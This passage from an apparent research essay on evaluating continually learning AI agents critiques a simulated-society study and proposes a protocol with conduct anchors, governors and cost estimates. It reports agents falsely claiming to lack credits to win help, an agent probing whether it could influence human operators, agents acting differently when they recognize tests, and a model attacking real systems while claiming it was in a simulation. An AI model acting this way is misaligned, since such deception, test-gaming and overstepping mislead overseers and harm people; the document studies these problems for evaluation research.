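| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 4 |
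| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 12 |

A simulated society that runs for weeks can reveal behavior that short tests miss. Agents in the Claude world committed no crimes, but some told one agent after another that they had run out of credits and would shut down without help, when records showed they still had credits. Such a scheme requires an economy, other agents and time. The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes because they did too little even to survive, and all of them died within seven days. The crime count alone would not reveal the false claims or the inactivity.

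Gizmodo criticized the experiment because it didn't seem to define a crime. The later paper defines the term, but the counts are still hard to interpret. Emergence AI reports 352 crimes in the mixed world, while the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237 violations.

The number of repeats is a more serious problem. Akkil and colleagues ran each world "several times," without saying how many, and published figures from one representative run of each. They report that the overall pattern was consistent between runs. But if "several" meant three, a world with an even chance of collapse would still end the same way all three times in a quarter of such experiments. The ten agents in a world also can't be counted as independent results, because they react to one another, and one act of arson can start a feud that involves them all.

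This matters most for the claim that agents pick up bad behavior from their neighbors. Emergence AI reports that Claude agents, peaceful in their own world, turned to intimidation and theft in the mixed one. According to the paper, the two Claude agents there committed three violations in 8,168 actions, all by the same agent. Grok agents committed violations in 4.6 percent of their actions in their own world but only 0.4 percent in the mixed one. Influence from neighbors could explain both changes, but so could chance events early in a run. Even agents with the same model in the same world differed widely, with the three Gemini agents in the mixed world having violation rates of 7.8, 3.1 and 0.6 percent.

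Akkil and colleagues present these findings as illustrations rather than causal claims, which seems right. Testing the influence of neighbors would require many mixed and unmixed worlds, with models randomly assigned to roles. The experiment also has no frozen agents and no world without voting, so it cannot separate the effects of learning or governance from those of the model. Agents had some access to live news and the internet, which makes the world more realistic but the test less isolated. It also makes exact repetition impossible unless the experimenter switches these sources off.

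### When the agent recognizes a test

Conduct anchors are unreliable if an agent behaves differently when it believes it is being tested. Agents can notice that their surroundings are artificial. Emergence AI describes an agent named Mira that began to treat the human operators as experimental subjects, checking whether its public posts could influence them. This single anecdote does not show how often agents notice or whether noticing changes their conduct.

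The bias could go in either direction. An agent that suspects a test may follow the rules more carefully, so its anchors would make it look safer than it is. Or it may decide that nothing in a simulation matters and break rules that it would follow in real work. Agents can also mistake a real environment for a simulated one. In one of the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, a model attacked real systems while arguing that it was in a simulation.

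Changes in recognition can look like changes in conduct. Let q be the share of anchors that the agent recognizes as tests, v₁ its violation rate on those, and v₀ its rate on the rest. Then

measured rate = q·v₁ + (1 − q)·v₀.

Suppose the purchasing assistant breaks the rules on 17 percent of orders it believes are ordinary work and on 1 percent of orders it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes 10 percent of the anchors as tests at one checkpoint and 60 percent at a later one, its measured rate falls from 15.4 to 7.4 percent. This 8-point fall is as large as the governor's whole effect in the invented experiment, even though the assistant's conduct in ordinary work has not changed.

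Repeated anchors may become easier to recognize, even when each test uses a copy of the assistant that cannot learn from the test. This is because the original assistant keeps learning from the stream what normal orders look like. For example, an anchor with an unfamiliar supplier and a price of $1,001, just above the approval limit, may go unnoticed at task 25 but stand out at task 150. Published anchors may also end up in the training data of later language models.

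The company can measure how well the assistant recognizes tests by showing separate copies a mix of anchors and ordinary orders at each checkpoint and asking which are tests. To check whether recognition changes the assistant's behavior, it can give other copies the same conduct anchors with and without a note saying that the order is a drill. A large difference in rule-breaking between the two conditions would suggest that the ordinary anchor scores depend on whether the assistant believes it is being tested. The company can also make anchors harder to recognize by building them from real orders in the stream and changing only the amount or the supplier.

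These steps deal with anchors that stand out from other simulated work. They do not help if the assistant recognizes the whole simulator, because it then knows that all of its work is part of a test. Only a comparison with real work can show how much that matters.

### Agents whose weights change

Many of the 2026 studies of language-model agents keep the model's weights frozen. The agents in Chen et al., Lin et al., and Das et al. learn only through the harness. AgarCL and Forager train weights, but in small networks that learn a game from scratch. There is much less evidence about large language models that update their weights over a long, changing stream of work, and results from frozen models or small networks may not apply to them.

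Agents that update their own weights could fail in additional ways. PPO's decline in Forager happened in the network itself, whereas a frozen model with too many notes can start learning afresh if someone clears them. A weight update can also affect behavior unrelated to the task that prompted it, as when Shao and colleagues found that small models became less safe during training. Weight changes are also harder to read than notes, so the governor must rely more on tests.

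*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that the risks of continual learning are much more severe when people cannot read the updates and nothing limits how far the agent moves from the version that passed its tests. The essay also notes a weakness of storing updates as text, which is that an agent can copy files to other agents much more easily than it can copy weights. A governor that works well on one assistant's notes may therefore be inadequate when hundreds of assistants share them.

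If the purchasing company replaces its frozen model with one that trains on each week's orders, it needs to repeat the experiment, because its existing results come from a different kind of learner.

### Testing the prediction itself

The most direct test of transfer is to predict deployment records from simulated scores before the records exist. The company would write down its predictions, let the assistant draft real orders, and then compare the predictions with the records of those drafts. A person would check the orders before sending them, which catches attempted violations before they do harm.

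The prediction must allow for differences in the mix of work. If sₖ is the simulated violation rate for situation k, and nₖ is the number of times that situation arises in deployment, the expected number of violations is

n₁s₁ + n₂s₂ + … + n_K s_K.

Suppose the governed learner's 9 percent violation rate in simulation averages 15 percent on approval anchors and 3 percent on anchors about confidential quotes, with equal numbers of each. In its first month of real work, it handles 80 orders above $1,000 and 400 messages in which it could reveal a quote. At the simulated rates, the company should expect 12 violations of each rule, or 24 in 480 opportunities (5 percent). A 5 percent rate in real work would therefore match the simulation, although comparing it directly with 9 percent would suggest that the learner behaves better in real work.

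The company must also look for violations in the same way in the simulation and in deployment. Deployment records usually contain only the problems that somebody noticed, so reviewers should score a random sample of real orders with the same rules and judge as in the simulation.

One accurate prediction could be luck, and the company will often need to know which of several assistants is best rather than the exact rate for one. It could run several versions on real drafts and check whether they rank in the same order as in simulation. A simulation with no predictive value would get the order of three versions right one time in 6, and the order of five one time in 120. The simulation should also predict better than a simpler method, such as an ordinary benchmark that resets the assistant after every task.

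Predictions are likely to become less accurate as the deployed assistant learns. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that developers can hardly build up months of connected memories before release, and that invented memories may lack the chains of cause and effect that form in real use. It describes a more expensive alternative, which is to test checkpoints regularly during deployment. The purchasing company could do this by copying the assistant's real notes into the simulator each month, giving that copy the anchors, and making a new prediction for the next month.

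Early behavior might help predict later behavior, but this also needs testing on new runs. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the first week of a simulated society may be enough to forecast how it ends, because their five worlds had clearly diverged by then. But two of the five had already lost all their agents that week, and the researchers saw the pattern only after they knew every outcome. A convincing test would fix the forecasting rule first and then apply it to worlds that are still running.

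## What would a complete protocol look like?

A complete protocol fixes every choice that could affect the result before anyone sees a result. It has eight steps:

1. State the claim. Write down which arms to compare, on which measure, what size of difference matters and how many runs will test it. List all other comparisons as secondary.
2. Freeze the rules and the scoring. Date every rule that the agent must follow, record the version of every grader, and decide how to score cheating, crashes and runs that a monitor stops.
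3. Generate and seal the schedules and anchors. Draw the task lists, drift times and labeled random numbers for all runs, work out which anchors will change their correct answer, and publish a digital fingerprint of the files.
4. Verify that every task is solvable within the rules. If one is not, repair it and seal the files again.
5. Run the arms. Start each run from the same saved agent, give matching runs the same schedule, and mix the order in which the arms run.
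6. Save and test checkpoints, using copies that cannot learn from the anchors.
7. Analyze the results as planned. Treat each run as one observation, and label any analysis added later as exploratory.
8. Release the records, including failed runs and rejected edits.

In pseudocode, steps 5 and 6 look like this for a stream of 150 tasks:

```
for each schedule:
    for each arm, in random order:
        agent = copy of the starting agent
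        test(agent, 0)
        for t = 1 to 150:
            agent works on task t
            if the arm allows learning:
                edit = change the agent proposes
                verdict = governor's decision, or "accept" if there is none
                save edit and verdict
                if verdict is "accept": apply edit
            if t is 50, 100 or 150: test(agent, t)

test(agent, t):
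    copy the agent, its workspace and its governor
    switch off learning in the copy
    for each anchor:
        score the copy in a fresh world, under the rules in force after task t
    delete the copy
```

In the governed arms, the governor also checks each order before the agent sends it, both in the stream and in the tests.

### Preparing and checking the tasks

ReScopeBench, by Huang and colleagues, is a good model for step 4. They replay a known solution to every task in order, with the scheduled changes applied, to check that each solution works within the agent's budget and that the grader gives it the expected score. They also check that an agent could discover each silent change and correct for it within the budget. They freeze the tasks, tools, budgets, schedules and graders and start testing models only after these checks.

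Each conduct anchor must be solvable without breaking the rules, as Das and colleagues require of every safety test in SEABench. Suppose the invented purchasing assistant must place an urgent $1,200 order, but the simulated manager never answers requests for approval. The assistant can only fail the task or break the rule, so a violation would be little evidence of how it behaves when it has a choice.

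A solvable task can still be too hard to be informative. *MC-EvoBench* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether experience helps agents in the video game Minecraft. After an agent practices, the experimenters freeze what it has saved and give it a new task in a reset world. They compare related practice with no practice, unrelated practice, and related practice in shuffled order. Over five seeds, related practice brought no reliable gain in any of three task groups, and the one small gain depended on a single seed. But many agents failed early, while collecting wood or crafting, so their skill at later stages remained unknown. A pilot with the starting agent can reveal such a bottleneck before the main experiment.

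Software can enforce some of the separation between learning and testing. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026), the programs that run the learning process reject any task file that contains hidden tests. A separate program scores the archived results and checks for missing cases, duplicates and changed code. The experimenters archive incomplete runs, restart them from the beginning under a new number, and leave the partial runs out of the analysis. Excluding a partial run is sensible after a power failure, but if a monitor stops a run because the agent left the simulation, that run must stay in the analysis as a violation.

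### Who may see what

The table shows what the agent, the governor and the evaluator may each see. The evaluator includes the people and programs that run and score the experiment.

| Information | Agent | Governor | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current task and published rules | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Success or failure in the stream | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Governor's validation tasks | No | Yes | Yes |
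| Future tasks and silent changes | No | No | Yes |
| Anchor tasks | Test copy only | Test copy only | Yes |
| Anchor answers and scores | No | No | Yes |
| Conduct scores | No | No | Yes |
| Which arm an output came from | Not told | Not told | Hidden from judges until they finish scoring |

Das and colleagues similarly separate skill from conduct. Their agents see feedback on whether they completed a task, but never their safety scores, because seeing those scores could change the behavior being tested. The simulation can still include ordinary consequences, such as a manager's complaint about an unapproved order. The drift schedule should then specify when such complaints occur.

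The governor needs more information than the agent. In *HarnessEvolve* (2026), a system for revising agent harnesses, a separate reviewer rejects edits that copy failed questions and their correct answers into the harness. The reviewer needs access to the answers to recognize copies of them. It would also need access to the anchors to check for leaked anchors in the same way, so the evaluator has to search the agent's saved notes for them after the run.

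Even when a governor is well isolated, its validation tasks can become less reliable with reuse, because edits that pass by chance accumulate. If an agent proposed 60 edits that had no effect, the governor would accept about 28 of them at the 46 percent acceptance rate calculated earlier for a 50-task check. *PACE* (2026), a method for deciding which self-edits to accept, addresses this problem by treating each decision as a statistical test. The records should show whether the governor used fresh validation tasks or a stricter acceptance rule.

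### What the purchasing experiment would cost

The invented company's main claim is that its governor makes the learning assistant break fewer rules. It has four arms of 41 runs, the number that the earlier sample-size calculation gave for this comparison. In each run, the assistant works through 150 learning tasks and takes tests at the start and after tasks 50, 100 and 150. Each test has 150 skill anchors, 50 for each kind of work, and 20 conduct anchors. If an episode is one attempt at one task, each run needs

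150 + 4 × (150 + 20) = 830 episodes,

and the whole experiment needs

4 × 41 × 830 = 136,120 episodes.

At an assumed 10 cents per episode, this would cost about $13,600. The anchors account for 82 percent of the episodes.

The company earlier considered seven checkpoints with 30 skill anchors each. Using fewer checkpoints with more anchors makes small losses easier to detect, but leaves no test just before the customs form changes. The company can still save the assistant's state at that point and test it later if the results are puzzling. Because it knows the schedule in advance, it can also replace any anchor that the new form would make meaningless. This leaves 130 skill anchors whose answers never change and 20 import anchors whose answers do.

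Three task orders and two arrangements of the imports make six versions of the stream, and 41 runs do not divide evenly among them. A 42nd run in each arm would give seven runs per version and add 3,320 episodes.

The total does not include tests of the governor's individual decisions. At 60 per run, the governed learner proposes 2,460 edits. The company could sample a tenth of them and test the assistant on 20 hidden tasks before and after each sampled edit, which would take another 9,840 episodes. Running both learner arms again without drift would add 68,060 episodes.

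A smaller study could save money in several ways. Each row of the table makes one cut to the full design.

| Cut | Episodes left | Claim lost |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated tests of identical starting agents | 122,180 | None |
| All conduct anchors | 123,000 | Whether learning or governance changes rule-breaking on comparable orders |
| Frozen arm with governor | 102,090 | Whether the governor affects a learner more than a frozen agent |
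| Both frozen arms | 68,060 | The claim above, and how much of the change in scores comes from learning |
| Checkpoints after tasks 50 and 100 | 80,360 | How much the assistant learned and then forgot |
| 120 of the 150 skill anchors | 57,400 | Small differences in forgetting |
| 36 of the 41 runs in each arm | 16,600 | Moderate differences in conduct, and how often rare failures occur |

The first cut loses no information because the learner and the frozen assistant are identical before task 1. For each schedule, the company needs to test that starting agent only once with the governor and once without it. Dropping the conduct anchors would save less than 10 percent of the episodes, but the company could no longer support its main claim.

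If the company cares only about that claim, it could keep 41 runs of the two learner arms, giving the conduct anchors at the start and end and the skill anchors only at the end. This is much better than cutting the number of runs. It takes 340 episodes per run and 27,880 in all, about a fifth of the full design. The company still needs the skill anchors to rule out a governor that blocks every edit.

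Testing whether the governor helps the learner more than the frozen assistant would take the 59 runs per arm estimated earlier, or 195,880 episodes.

### A one-page results form

The form below reports the invented experiment. The figures for revision, cost and runs with a harmful note are new, and the rest come from earlier sections.

- **Main claim:** the governor reduces the learner's rule-breaking.
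- **Result:** a fall of 8 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2 to 14.
- **Conditions:** one language model, three kinds of work, one silent change, 150 learning tasks, 41 runs per arm.
- **Departures from the plan:** none.

| Measure | Frozen | Frozen with governor | Learner | Learner with governor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill: final success on unchanged anchors | 55% | 55% | 65% | 62% |
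| Forgetting: average loss after each block | 0 points | 0 points | 4.7 points | 3 points |
| Revision: new customs form filed correctly | 10% | 10% | 60% | 45% |
| Conduct: rule-breaking at the end | 5% | 4% | 17% | 9% |
| Conduct: runs with a harmful note | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 4 of 41 | 1 of 41 |
| Governor error: harmful edits accepted | – | – | – | 30% |
| Governor error: useful edits rejected | – | – | – | 20% |
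| Cost: computing per order (frozen = 1) | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |

Reporting the measures separately reveals a problem that a single skill score would hide. The governor lowers success on unchanged anchors by only 3 points but lowers revision by 15. It may be rejecting edits that the new customs form makes necessary, so the company should first examine the useful edits the governor rejected. A published version would also give a confidence interval for each measure, along with the accuracy matrix.

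The line for conditions follows *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), which proposes a minimum package for reproducible evaluations: exact versions of the environment and tasks, full logs of each step, a classification of failures, statistics that cover poor runs as well as averages, and a statement of the conditions tested. The paper notes that tools already exist for versions, logs and statistics, but that classifying failures automatically and mapping conditions systematically require new ones. The purchasing company could classify a sample of failures by hand.

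### The 2025 survey's reporting proposals

In their 2025 survey, Gao and colleagues proposed separate standards for short and long tests of self-evolving agents. Short tests measure quick improvement on similar tasks, while long tests measure what an agent accumulates and retains across a changing stream of tasks.

| Aspect | Short horizon | Long horizon |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent keeps | Nothing between tasks | Weights, prompts, memory and tools |
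| Tasks | Fixed benchmark or similar variants | Changing stream, with versioned tasks and groups of unfamiliar ones |
| Budget | Limit per task | Limits per stage and in total, with a policy on memory growth |
| Records | Seeds, prompts, versions, full traces and costs | The same, plus checkpoints, replayable runs, retention tests and update decisions |
| Main measures | Success by attempt, area under the learning curve | Forgetting, backward transfer, success on unfamiliar tasks |
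| Safety | Scores for each episode | Repeated tests that track changes over time |
| Human help | Time and interventions per episode | Total time, and interventions per stage |

The eight-step protocol describes a long-horizon test and matches most of the right-hand column. The purchasing company would need to add one item from the protocol, a limit on the size of the assistant's notes. Gao and colleagues also recommend reporting who chose the tasks, where the feedback came from and how often people intervened. These three facts would fit on the results form.

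Unlike the survey's standards, the protocol requires a paired frozen agent, arms with and without a governor, and a number of runs chosen to match the claim. It also hides the anchors from the governor and separates forgetting from revision. The survey's formula for forgetting compares the latest score on a task with the best so far, so it does not distinguish the two.

The survey also proposes cost-per-gain, which divides total cost by the improvement over a baseline plus a small constant that prevents division by zero. In the invented experiment, the ungoverned learner uses as much computing over 150 tasks as the frozen assistant would use on 300 orders, and it gains 10 points, so it uses 30 orders' worth of computing per point. The governed learner uses 450 orders' worth for 7 points, or about 64 per point. The governor looks inefficient by this measure because the ratio leaves out the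 8 points of rule-breaking that the governor prevents. The ratio also becomes negative if learning lowers the score. Cost and gain are better reported separately, as they are on the form.

Gao and colleagues applied their long-horizon standard to EvoAgent, an agent that plays Minecraft. EvoAgent carries experience between tasks and has a limit on steps per subtask. Its reported results include success rates and training times but lack scheduled retention tests, forgetting curves, and any outside test of how safety changes over time. A form should also contain the original scores so that readers can check calculated gains. The survey's entry for EvoAgent lists a relative gain of about 105.9 percent in overall success, but the scores it gives, 21.80 and 30.29 percent, imply a gain of 39 percent.

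### Existing benchmarks compared

The table compares six benchmarks and studies with eight requirements of the protocol. "Part" means that the design covers only some of the requirement.

| Benchmark or study | Recorded drift | Anchors on frozen copies | Retention | Revision | Conduct | Paired frozen agent | Varied governor | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, EvoPathBench | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes | Part | Part |
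| Huang and colleagues, ReScopeBench | Yes | Part | Yes | Yes | No | Part | No | No |
| Chen and colleagues, four drifting streams | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Part | Part | No |
| Coursey and colleagues, robot simulations | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Das and colleagues, SEABench | No | Part | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Song and colleagues, MC-EvoBench | No | Part | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |

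None of the six meets all eight requirements. EvoPathBench comes closest, meeting five in full and three in part. It penalizes agents for breaking trading limits but includes the penalty in the overall score, so a profitable rule-breaker and a cautious trader could score the same. Its experiments with safeguards vary how a learner accepts edits but do not add the same governor to a frozen agent. It covers many different streams, but its repeated tests reuse the artifact from a single learning run.

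The other partial entries have similar explanations. ReScopeBench checks snapshots of an agent's notes but does not repeat a fixed set of tasks. Its comparison agent can also save notes during a task before losing them. Chen and colleagues used the starting agent's initial scores as their baseline and removed the acceptance check from only one of their three methods. SEABench and MC-EvoBench freeze what the agent has learned and test it on new tasks, but only after learning has ended.

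Two other benchmarks vary what the agent keeps rather than how a governor controls it. *EvoLink-Bench* compares an agent that loses its saved state, one that keeps the state but cannot update it, and one that can both keep and update it. It also records retries within a task separately from lasting updates, so a successful second attempt does not count as learning. *PAST-Bench* compares agents with and without saved state, and cautions that a difference between their scores does not by itself prove self-evolution.

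The results of a comparison table depend heavily on the choice of columns. The papers on EvoPathBench, ReScopeBench, *EvoLink-Bench* and MC-EvoBench each contain such a table, and in every case only the paper's own benchmark fully meets all the criteria. Tables can also seem to disagree when their criteria differ. *EvoLink-Bench* credits EvoArena with testing the revision of knowledge, while Huang and colleagues give EvoArena no credit for the stricter combination of "revision and retention." The eight columns above likewise favor tests of governed agents in changing environments, and a benchmark can be excellent for its own purpose without meeting most of them.

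Extending EvoPathBench would probably take less work than building a new benchmark. Its trading tasks, one of six task families, already have binding limits on position size, order size, turnover, losses and short selling. Researchers could report violations of these limits separately from trading returns, add a governor to both the learning and frozen agents, and repeat the learning process on each stream. The trading tasks would then meet all eight requirements, but they would still lack rules that depend on judgment, such as when an assistant may share a confidential quote.
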